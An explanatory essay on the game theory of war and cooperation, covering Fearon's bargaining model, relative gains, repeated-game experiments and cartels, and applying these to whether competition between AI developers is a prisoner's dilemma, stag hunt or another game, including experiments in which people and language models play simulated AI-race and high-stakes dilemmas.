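Suppose states A and B are dividing $100, and A makes a final demand without knowing whether war would cost B $10 or $40. After that cost, B expects war to leave it with $40 if the cost is low and $10 if it is high. B will therefore accept a demand for $60 in either case, but will accept a demand for $90 only if its cost is high. If A thinks the chance of the high cost is 60 per cent and expects $30 from war, demanding $90 gives it an expected 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = $66. That is more than the certain $60, so A demands $90 and takes a 40 per cent risk of war. B could say that its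 cost is low, but it would say this whether or not it was true, so A learns nothing from the claim.

Costly actions are more convincing than words. A state that mobilises its army shows that it is willing to take risks, but it also makes war more likely. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that his country would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave such warnings little weight because they knew Russia had a reason to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his country had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence, but revealing how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

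Fearon himself saw a weakness in this explanation. If private information about military strength were often important, we would expect leaders to lower their estimates of their own chances of winning when an opponent refuses to back down. He knew of no clear case of this in the diplomatic record, though leaders often revised their views of an opponent's willingness to fight. He suggested that disagreements about strength may more often come from leaders' limited ability to analyse a complicated situation.

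**Commitment problems.** Even if both sides know everything relevant, a bargain can fail because one side will later gain by breaking its promise. Fearon's main example is a shift in power. Suppose two states dispute territory that yields 10 a year, which is worth 100 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. State A would have a 30 per cent chance of winning a war today, but a 70 per cent chance from next year onwards. War costs each side 20, and the winner keeps the territory forever.

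Fighting today is worth 30 − 20 = 10 to A and 70 − 20 = 50 to B. Both would prefer a permanent split that gave A 3 a year and B 7, worth 30 and 70. But from next year, war will be worth only 10 to B, so A can then demand 9 a year and leave B with 1. Even if A gives B all 10 this year, B can expect only 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 from peace, compared with 50 from fighting now. So B attacks, and the two states together lose 40.

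In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, and c_B is the declining state's cost of war, measured in years of the territory's full yield. In the example, the left side is 0.33 and the right side is 0.02. The declining state may not expect anyone to attack it later. It fights because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the same reasoning to states that expect AI to shift the balance of power.

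The rising state can sometimes prevent this by giving up part of its new strength. In earlier centuries, European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. A bargain can also fail because a concession would strengthen the side that receives it. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more.

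A first-strike advantage creates another commitment problem. In the $100 example, if whichever state attacks first wins with probability f, each state needs at least 100f − 20 dollars to refrain from attacking. If f is 60 per cent, each needs $40, and they can still agree. Above 70 per cent, their demands add up to more than $100, so no peaceful split is stable, although both would prefer many such splits to war. Repeated dealings may not help, because a state that has been destroyed cannot retaliate in the next round. Fearon thought that first-strike advantages rarely cause war on their own, and more often narrow the bargaining range, which makes other problems harder to solve.

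**Some stakes are hard to divide.** Two princes cannot both sit on the same throne. If the only possible outcomes are all or nothing, there may be none that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon found this the least convincing of his three reasons, because states can pay each other, link one dispute to another, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to allocate construction contracts. When states can't do these things, the obstacle is often domestic politics rather than the stake. Powell (2006) treats indivisibility as a commitment problem. Two states could hold a lottery with the same odds as a war and avoid the damage of fighting, but the loser might then refuse to hand over the prize.

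Fearon assumed that each state is a single rational actor, though he accepted that leaders may misjudge the costs of war or leave soldiers and citizens to bear them. UC San Diego's *The Causes of War* adds a fourth reason, the "costs of peace", to Fearon's three. If each state in the $100 example had to spend $25 on weapons to deter the other, peace would leave them $50 between them, while a war that ended the need for those weapons would leave them $60.

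### Relative gains

A state may also reject a profitable deal because its rival would gain more. The test for this motive is whether a party would give up some of its own gain to reduce the other's. Wanting a larger share is not enough to show it, because a party that cares only about its own gains wants a larger share too. When a good is divided, more for one side means less for the other, as Miller (2024) notes in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*.

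Suppose two parties can divide a gain of 6, and each values a deal at its own gain minus w times the other's. The first party accepts a gain of g only if g is greater than w(6 − g), which means g must be above 6w/(1 + w). The same minimum applies to the second party's gain.

| Weight on the other's gain (w) | First party's gain in a deal that benefits both |
|---|---|
| 0 | between 0 and 6 |
| 0.25 | between 1.2 and 4.8 |
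| 0.5 | between 2 and 4 |
| 0.9 | between 2.84 and 3.16 |
| 1 | none |

Concern for relative gains narrows the range of mutually beneficial deals around an even split, but the range disappears only when w reaches 1, as with the construction firms that cared only about their lead. If the parties have different weights, a mutually beneficial deal exists as long as the product of their weights is less than 1. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5, for instance, the first party must gain between 3.6 and 4.

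These results assume that the parties can divide the gain however they like. If w is 0.5 and the only deal on offer gives the first party a gain of 5 and the second a gain of 1, the second party will refuse it. A side payment of slightly more than 1 from the first party to the second would make the deal acceptable to both. A moderate concern for relative gains can therefore block a deal when such payments are impossible.

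The number of rivals also matters. Suppose three states each care only about their lead over the average of the other two. If two of them make a deal that gains each of them 3, each one's lead grows by 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Both benefit at the third state's expense, though the same deal would be worthless to them if they were the only two states.

A state that cares only about its own wealth, not its rank, may still refuse a deal that lets a rival gain more if the rival could use the difference to attack it later. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributes states' concern for relative gains to the constraints they face rather than different preferences. This would also explain why, as Open University's *China and the USA* notes, many realists expect the concern to be strongest towards powerful and hostile rivals. If the concern comes from fear of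 attack, a credible limit on how the rival can use its gains would make more deals acceptable, but it would not help if the state simply wants to stay ahead.

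## Do people and AI models cooperate when the theory says they should?

Experimenters test the theory of repeated games by paying people to play them. A laboratory game can't go on forever, so they end it at random. After each round, a die roll or a computer determines whether the pair will play again, and the chance of another round serves as the discount factor. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, most of which used this method. The data cover 157,170 choices by 2,415 people under 32 combinations of payoffs and discount factor.

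### Beginners and experienced players

The first experiments gave the theory little support. In 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan raised the discount factor from about 0.1 to 0.9, and first-round cooperation rose only from 19 to 36 per cent. But their subjects played each version of the game once, against a programmed opponent, and only the best player won a prize.

In later experiments, people played many repeated games, each with a new partner. Dal Bó and Fréchette used the results to estimate how many people would cooperate in the first round with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs.

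| Discount factor | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners barely respond to the discount factor, while experienced players respond strongly. The theory is therefore a better guide to rivals who have had many similar dealings than to those facing a situation for the first time.

### Why an equilibrium is not enough

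By the seventh game, 49 per cent of people cooperated in the first round when the discount factor was high enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, compared with 14 per cent when it wasn't. About half of the players still defected when they could have sustained cooperation.

One reason players may not cooperate is that they doubt the other player will. For the two construction firms, grim trigger sustains high bids from a discount factor of 1/2, but this calculation assumes that each firm expects the other to play grim trigger too. Suppose Firm A thinks Firm B is equally likely to play grim trigger or to bid low in every round. With a discount factor of 0.6, grim trigger earns Firm A a total of 7.5 against the first type and 1.5 against the second, an average of 4.5. Always bidding low earns 6.5 and 2.5, which gives the same average. Above 0.6, grim trigger has the higher average,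 and game theorists call cooperation risk dominant.

If T is the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection and S from cooperating against a defector, cooperation is risk dominant when

δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

The numerator adds the temptation to defect, T − R, to the loss from cooperating with someone who defects, P − S. That loss doesn't affect whether cooperation is an equilibrium. If a firm that bid high alone lost 15 instead of getting 0, the equilibrium threshold would still be 1/2, but the threshold for risk dominance would rise to 0.9. In an experiment with equivalent payoffs and a discount factor of 0.75, very few people cooperated.

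Across all the experiments, 56 per cent of people cooperated at the start of their seventh game when cooperation was risk dominant, and 16 per cent when it was not. When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, it was about as rare as in games played once. Risk dominance didn't guarantee that most people would cooperate, and rates were high only when a player needed very little confidence that the other would cooperate. With the construction firms' payoffs, the confidence required falls from 50 per cent at a discount factor of 0.6 to 20 per cent at 0.75 and about 6 per cent at 0.9.

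People also carry their expectations from one partner to the next. They were 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, even though they were usually facing someone else. When the payoffs make cooperation and defection about equally attractive, a few early defections could push a whole group towards defecting. Dal Bó and Fréchette had worked on 40 per cent of the papers they pooled, but their main results also hold in data from other researchers.

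### When people know the last round

People may cooperate more in longer games because they like to cooperate with someone they will meet often, or because they fear future punishment. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) separated these two explanations. In the study, 390 students played either games with a 3/4 chance of another round, which last four rounds on average, or games of exactly four rounds. The study also included shorter games of both kinds.

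In the fourth round, 35 per cent of people cooperated if the game might continue, but only 11 per cent did if they knew the round was the last, which is about the rate in a one-shot game. People anticipated this from the first round, when 46 per cent cooperated in the open-ended games and 35 per cent in the fixed ones, although both had the same expected length.

That 35 per cent is still well above the zero that backward induction predicts. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) examined whether people eventually learn to defect from the start. They reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one in which people played up to 30 games of four or eight rounds. Players gradually settled on cooperating until a planned round and then defecting, or defecting sooner if the other player did so first. With experience, they moved the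 planned defection earlier, as the theory predicts, but very slowly. In the eight-round game with the milder temptation to defect, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90 per cent while cooperation in the last rounds collapsed.

Embrey and colleagues also tested the common view that long games encourage cooperation because people find it hard to reason backwards from the last round. They designed an eight-round game with a strong temptation to defect and a four-round game with a weaker one, so that cooperating required the same confidence in the other player in each. First-round cooperation was mostly between 40 and 60 per cent in both. A longer game seems to help mainly because it increases what two cooperators stand to gain. A known deadline harms cooperation, but the damage may stay confined to the last rounds for a long time.

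### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1980 Robert Axelrod published the results of two tournaments in which computer programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Fourteen game theorists submitted strategies for the first, which had a fixed number of rounds. The second drew 62 entries, some from readers of computer magazines, and each of its rounds had a 99.654 per cent chance of being followed by another. Tit-for-tat won both tournaments.

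Tit-for-tat won on total points because it cooperated profitably with many other entries, though it never outscored its opponent in a match. It defects only after the other player has defected, so the best it can do in any single match is tie. In a field of programs that always defected, it would have finished last.

Later work weakened the case for tit-for-tat as the best strategy. Its threat to retaliate is not credible if the player is patient, and two copies can spend many rounds retaliating against each other after one mistake. In 1993 simulations by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift did well. It cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise. After an accidental defection, two players who use it both defect in the next round and then return to cooperating.

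But people hardly ever use that strategy. When Dal Bó and Fréchette compared studies that had asked people for their strategies or inferred them from play, always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat accounted for most behaviour in 15 of 17 versions of the game. Unconditional cooperation was rare. Tit-for-tat also won Axelrod's tournaments, which measured how well programs scored against a particular set of rivals.

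### How long price cartels last

Students in Dal Bó's experiment earned about $19 each, and in one version cooperating with a defector cost a player 12.5 cents. Such games are good for comparisons, because an experimenter can change only the discount factor or the final round and see how play changes. They are weak evidence of how often companies would cooperate. Companies play for far more money, can talk to each other and employ people to study their rivals. They also have to estimate payoffs that an experimenter would show to players.

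Price cartels offer evidence from real firms with large sums at stake. A cartel has to be self-enforcing, and its members profit at their customers' expense. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a review of many earlier studies, found that cartels last about five years on average, though many break up within a year and many others survive much longer. *Evaluating Leniency* (Zhou) reports that international cartels of the 1990s lasted eight years on average.

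These figures cover only discovered cartels, which most estimates put at between 10 and 33 per cent of all cartels, according to Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*. Undiscovered cartels may have lasted longer, because no authority broke them up, or ended sooner, because a cartel that collapses within months gives investigators little time to notice it. The figures also do not measure how often firms that could have formed a cartel failed to agree on one.

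Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, distinguished international cartels that competition authorities ended from those that ended "naturally" through cheating, disagreement or new competitors. A cartel's chance of ending from any cause rose significantly after 1995, when authorities stepped up their efforts. Changes in firms' own discount rates also affected how long cartels lasted, as one would expect if patience sustains them.

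Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheating were more likely to collapse on their own. Under grim trigger, firms never have to carry out the threat while they cooperate, so a price war means that the agreement has failed. But in Green and Porter's model, price wars are a routine part of a working cartel. The finding fits grim trigger better, although cartels that were already in trouble may have had more cheating to punish.

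### People in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) designed a game that resembles competition between AI companies. Two people, each playing a company, repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. In each round, a company that chose Unsafe earned 2.4 points if its rival chose Safe and 2 if its rival chose Unsafe. A company that chose Safe earned 1 point if its rival also chose Safe and 0.6 if its rival chose Unsafe.

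The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, for an expected nine rounds. The company with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. Only a company that won or tied could suffer a setback, which would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of the company's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

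If both companies always choose Safe, each expects 9 points from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize, or 59 in total. If both always choose Unsafe, each expects 18 from the rounds and 50 from the prize, or 68 before the risk of a setback. A maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent reduces that to 61.2, 27.2 or 6.8. At 10 per cent, the players are in deadlock, because both do better if they both choose Unsafe. At 60 and 90 per cent, both do much better if they both choose Safe, but a player can still turn a tie into a win by making one more Unsafe choice than its rival.

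Fernández Domingos and Han worked out the equilibria among four simple strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe.

| Maximum risk | Each player's expected points if both always choose Safe | Each player's expected points if both always choose Unsafe | Play in equilibrium | Unsafe choices by people after round one |
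|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | Unsafe | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | Unsafe | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | Safe | 56% |

The 338 people in the analysis responded to the risk far less than they would have in equilibrium. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare behaviour at the two higher risks, and found practically no difference. They later added a group facing a 10 per cent risk. Its members chose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation, but 69 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the group facing a 60 per cent risk. The difference in choices was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

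The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if the rival had just chosen it. This resembles tit-for-tat play in ordinary repeated games, and it means one company's risk-taking can spread to the other.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players in a pair had just chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was the opposite, with leaders taking more risk. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, and they caution against treating them as cause and effect.

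The experiment shows that people often match a rival's risk-taking when the risk falls on themselves. A setback cost only the player who suffered it, and never more than a few pounds, so we can't infer how a company's board would weigh a disaster that also harmed others.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player race and compared their first five rounds with those of 340 people. People chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and 54 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

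Most of the models also varied much less from game to game than people did from one another. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play by similarity and found eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, whereas every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into just two, and 95 per cent of those from GPT-5-nano fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano was the exception, as about half of its sequences fit no common pattern. A race between AI agents could therefore turn out very differently depending on which models the companies used.

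The models also differed in what influenced their choices. The rival's last move best predicted Claude Sonnet 5's choices, as it did people's. GPT-5-nano's choices depended most on the gap between the players, while those of two Gemini models depended most on the maximum risk.

It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test only to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17 per cent. A model with these weaknesses can produce a plausible series of moves without weighing the payoffs. The larger models may do much better, but their choices alone don't show that they were pursuing their interests in the race.

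### Models in high-stakes dilemmas

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 dilemmas with much higher imagined stakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the dilemmas from a database of AI risks. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state makes the same choice. Each model chose once for each side, and succeeded if the two choices together produced the highest total payoff. The models succeeded 61 per cent of the time on average.

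| Game | Dilemmas | Average success | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | 2% | 98% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 36% | 92% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% | 20% | 85% |
| Coordination (any match is good) | 180 | 80% | 50% | 92% |
| Battle of the sexes (both want to match, but on different options) | 141 | 47% | 23% | 68% |
| No conflict | 28 | 100% | 96% | 100% |

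Game theory predicts that self-interested players who meet once will score low in the prisoner's dilemma. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 2 per cent, so it was nearly always maximising the payoffs in the story, whereas Claude 4.5 Opus was not, with a score of 98 per cent. The stag hunt is a better test of whether models can reach a mutual benefit, because neither side gains by defecting if it expects the other to cooperate. GPT-5.2 scored only 31 per cent in it, well below several smaller models. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to newer ones.

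The wording of the dilemmas made a large difference. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, success in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken fell by about 11 percentage points on average. When they removed the stories and left only the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the models defected about 91 per cent of the time. The same model may therefore cooperate when acting as an adviser in a crisis but defect when given the payoff table for that crisis.

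Cobben and colleagues then rewrote the dilemmas to include messages between the players, binding contracts, penalties, side payments or a trusted mediator who privately recommends a choice to each side. Without these changes, the six models they tested had succeeded 62 per cent of the time. The mediator helped most, raising success by 31 percentage points, while contracts added only 3.

In chicken, contracts and messages did harm. Crashes, in which neither side gives way, rose from 6 per cent of games to 38 per cent with contracts and 26 per cent with messages. Models that learned the other side would swerve often drove straight on, which is the best reply if the other side does swerve. But both sides had received the same assurance, so they collided.

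## Is the race between AI developers a prisoner's dilemma?

In the summer of 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the AI companies' problem as a classic prisoner's dilemma. Everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down together, but a company that slows down alone risks losing. Both statements are also true in a stag hunt. But if its rivals had already stopped, a company would race ahead in a prisoner's dilemma and stop too in a stag hunt.

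### One table, three games

Suppose two AI developers face the same payoffs as the two construction firms, with pausing in place of bidding high and racing in place of bidding low. Each gets 3 if both pause and 1 if both race. A developer that races alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Now add a possible disaster that would leave both developers with −5, whichever of them caused it. It strikes with probability p if one developer races and p₂ if both do, and it can't happen if both pause. The expected payoffs are:

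- racing alone: 5(1 − p) − 5p = 5 − 10p
- pausing while the other races: 0(1 − p) − 5p = −5p
- both racing: 1(1 − p₂) − 5p₂ = 1 − 6p₂

| Risk if one races (p) | Risk if both race (p₂) | Race alone | Both pause | Both race | Pause alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 4 | 3 | 0.4 | −0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −1.25 | Stag hunt |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 3 | −1.4 | −1.25 | Concord (pausing is dominant) |

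At a risk of 10 per cent, racing is better whatever the other developer does, and both end up with 0.4. At 25 per cent, a developer does better to pause if its rival pauses, but to race if its rival races, because the danger is then there anyway and pausing would only give up its chance of the prize. If a second racer raises the risk to 40 per cent, however, joining the race adds to the danger, and pausing is better even against a rival that races.

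With these payoffs, racing against a rival that pauses is worthwhile only if p is below 20 per cent. This threshold falls to 4 per cent if a disaster would leave each developer with −45. With the original disaster payoff, it rises to about 47 per cent if a lone racer would win 10 instead of 5. Each developer uses its own estimate of the risk and counts only the losses it cares about, so two companies with the same technology can believe they are in different games.

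Even in a stag hunt, a developer may need a lot of trust that the other will pause before it pauses itself. If the risk is 25 per cent in both cases, pausing has the higher expected payoff only when the chance that the other will pause is above 60 per cent. This threshold rises to 89 per cent if the risk is 21 per cent, and falls to 14 per cent if the risk is 50 per cent.

A stag hunt also requires the two developers' risks to overlap, as they would if both systems were likely to fail for the same reason. If each developer that races independently causes a disaster with probability p, then p₂, the probability of disaster when both race, is 2p − p². The game then changes from a prisoner's dilemma to chicken when p passes 1/6 and to Concord when p passes 1/5, but it is never a stag hunt. So the common description of the race as either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt leaves out chicken and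 Concord. In chicken, each developer would like the other to be the one that pauses.

### Cutting safety to win

Earlier models treated safety as a matter of degree. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for weak capability by cutting precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

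A team gets 1 if it wins with a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all teams choose the same safety level and one of them lowers it by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

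s = µ/(en),

or at full safety if that expression is above 1. More teams therefore mean less safety. Each team expects to win less often, so it less often bears the extra risk it creates, while cutting a corner still adds just as much to its chance of winning.

The effect of information is more surprising. The table shows the chance of disaster when e is 1 and µ is 2, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

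| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to compensate by taking risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. A leader with a large lead can be careful, but one that is barely ahead has to cut almost all its precautions to stay ahead. Teams can't react this way if they don't know how close the race is.

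Lowering enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk with five uninformed teams from 60 to 20 per cent. Adding teams can also reduce the risk. When teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than corner-cutting, only weak teams take risks, and with five teams the winner is seldom weak. For example, if µ is 5 and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3 to 1.3 per cent.

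In the model, the dangerous information is about how capable rivals are. A pause depends on information about what rivals are doing, so the model is not an argument against monitoring. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that the race in this model is static, so teams never observe and respond to each other's moves. A team in the model also can't prevent the race by pausing, because some team always builds the AI.

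*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also links the number of competitors to risk. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and a larger share of the industry's resources goes to speed when there are more firms. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work, has a negative expected value for them. Similarly, in the worked example's stag hunt, two racing developers expect −0.5 each, and neither can do better by pausing alone.

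### Near and distant prizes

*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. In its model, developers work for many rounds, earning something in each, and compete for a large prize at the end. An unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one, but loses its gains to a disaster with probability p_r. Developers are always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, meaning they begin safely and then copy their rival's last move, as in tit-for-tat.

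If the prize is near, it is worth far more than the earnings along the way, and the model reduces to a table of payoffs per round. Two safe developers share the prize, and the payoff to each is set to 1. Two unsafe developers get s(1 − p_r) each, because they finish s times as fast but lose everything with probability p_r. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize, for an expected payoff of 2s(1 − p_r), and the safe one gets nothing. With s at 1.5, the payoffs are as follows.

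| Disaster risk (p_r) | Unsafe against safe | Both safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | Deadlock |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 75% | 0.75 | 1 | 0.375 | 0 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 0.3 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | Stag hunt |

Which game the developers are playing again depends on the risk of disaster, although the thresholds are much higher than in the worked example. One reason is that a disaster here only wipes out what the developer would have gained. Another is that the temptation to be unsafe is stronger. Ignoring the risk, an unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 3 instead of the 1 it would get if both were safe. In the worked example, it gets 5 instead of 3.

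Han and colleagues simulated the two highest risks. At 90 per cent, unsafe developers disappeared from the population. At 75 per cent they made up 81 per cent of it, even though the game is a stag hunt and everyone would have earned more if all had been safe. Safety did worse at 75 per cent because a developer needs to be more than 60 per cent sure that its rival will be safe before safety is the better choice, compared with about 18 per cent at the higher risk. Safety spread only when the risk was above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 per cent here, the point at which it becomes risk dominant. Showing that the AI race is a stag hunt is therefore not enough to show that developers will choose safety.

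Conditional safety doesn't help when the prize is near, because an unsafe rival gains a lead in the first round that a developer can't close by copying the rival afterwards. When the prize is distant, the earnings from each round matter more than the prize, and losing one round does little harm. In simulated races of a million rounds, again with a 75 per cent risk, unsafe developers made up only 13 to 20 per cent of the population. Reciprocity worked even when unsafe development was hard to detect. Han and colleagues concluded that announcing that AGI is imminent could speed up the race and reduce safety, since developers who believe the prize is near have less reason to reciprocate.

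### The case for a stag hunt

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that the race between states is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. A 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes the same argument about both companies and states. In its model, the winner of the race gets W and the loser gets −W, but everyone gets a much worse payoff if the winner loses control of its AI. If nobody builds the AI, everyone gets 0.

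Let a disaster be k times as bad as winning is good. A developer that builds the AI while its rival pauses expects (1 − p)W − pkW, which is less than the 0 it would get by pausing too if

p > 1/(1 + k).

If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, the risk has to be above 50 per cent to produce a stag hunt. That threshold falls to 10 per cent if a disaster is 9 times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. According to the essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and xAI's Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more.

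The answer depends mostly on k, which is hard to estimate for a particular executive. A commenter on the essay points out that someone who expects advanced AI to save them from ageing and death might value winning enormously. For that person, even a disaster that killed everyone might not be 9 times as bad as winning is good.

The payoff from losing the race does not appear in the threshold, so the essay concludes that fear of losing, however strong, never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct, but the fear still makes cooperation harder. Suppose p is 20 per cent and k is 9. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a developer should pause when it is more than 44 per cent sure that its rival will. If losing is five times as bad, it must be more than 71 per cent sure.

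Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, responds to the objection that the companies are clearly racing by comparing them to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The other cities' hurry does not show that hurrying is wise or which game they are in, because players in a stag hunt also race if they expect others to.

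### One optimist is enough

The argument so far assumes that the developers agree about the risk. Suppose one puts the risk at 25 per cent and the other at 10 per cent, and both think a second racer would not increase it. With the payoffs of the worked example, the more optimistic developer will race whatever its rival does. The cautious developer would have paused alongside a cautious rival. Against the optimist, it expects −1.25 from pausing and −0.5 from racing, so it races too.

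A cautious developer may race because it suspects its rival might be an optimist, even if the rival isn't one. Suppose one racer is enough to spoil a pause, and the developer thinks each rival has an independent 90 per cent chance of pausing. With four rivals, the chance that all of them will pause is 66 per cent, just above the 60 per cent the developer needs to justify pausing itself. With five, the chance falls to 59 per cent, so it should race.

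AI companies disagree about whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma. In September 2026, the head of Meta argued that each company already has reasons to slow down when safety requires it, because customers don't want misaligned agents and the law holds companies liable for harm (Business Standard, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). On this view, the companies are in something like Concord, and a joint slowdown is unnecessary. Even if he is right about the incentives, a company that underestimates the danger will see no reason to slow down.

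Developers who disagree about the risk can still both benefit from a joint pause. By its own estimate, the optimist in the example gets 0.4 if both race and 3 if both pause, so it would gain from an enforceable agreement to pause. But a developer that considers the risk low and also expects to win may prefer a race to a joint pause, which would make the game deadlock for that developer.

### A prize that ends the game

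In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of future retaliation can sustain cooperation. Several critics of a slowdown argue that the AI race will leave no time for retaliation. The essay quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that "breakout" from any agreement would be too easy and the incentive for it too great. It also quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligent AI and using it are the same act. If so, once one side succeeded, the other would have no means of retaliating.

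*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) develops the same objection by comparing AI with overfishing. Overfishing visibly shrinks the catch that nations compete for, and those nations deal with each other repeatedly. These conditions make cooperation easier, but the essay argues that AI lacks them because a leader's advantage may grow over time, outsiders can't easily see its progress or safety problems, and the first to succeed may stay ahead for good. If so, the race remains a prisoner's dilemma however long it lasts.

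For the construction firms, secret undercutting was profitable if the discount factor over the full delay before detection was below one half. If developers faced similar payoffs, one that saw a 60 per cent chance of settling the race before its rivals could respond would have a discount factor below one half, however patient it was. This is a serious objection to relying on retaliation. It matters less in a stag hunt, where a developer that trusts its rivals does not want to break the agreement, so no threat is needed. But if a developer cannot recover from misjudging a rival's intentions, it will want much more assurance before it pauses.

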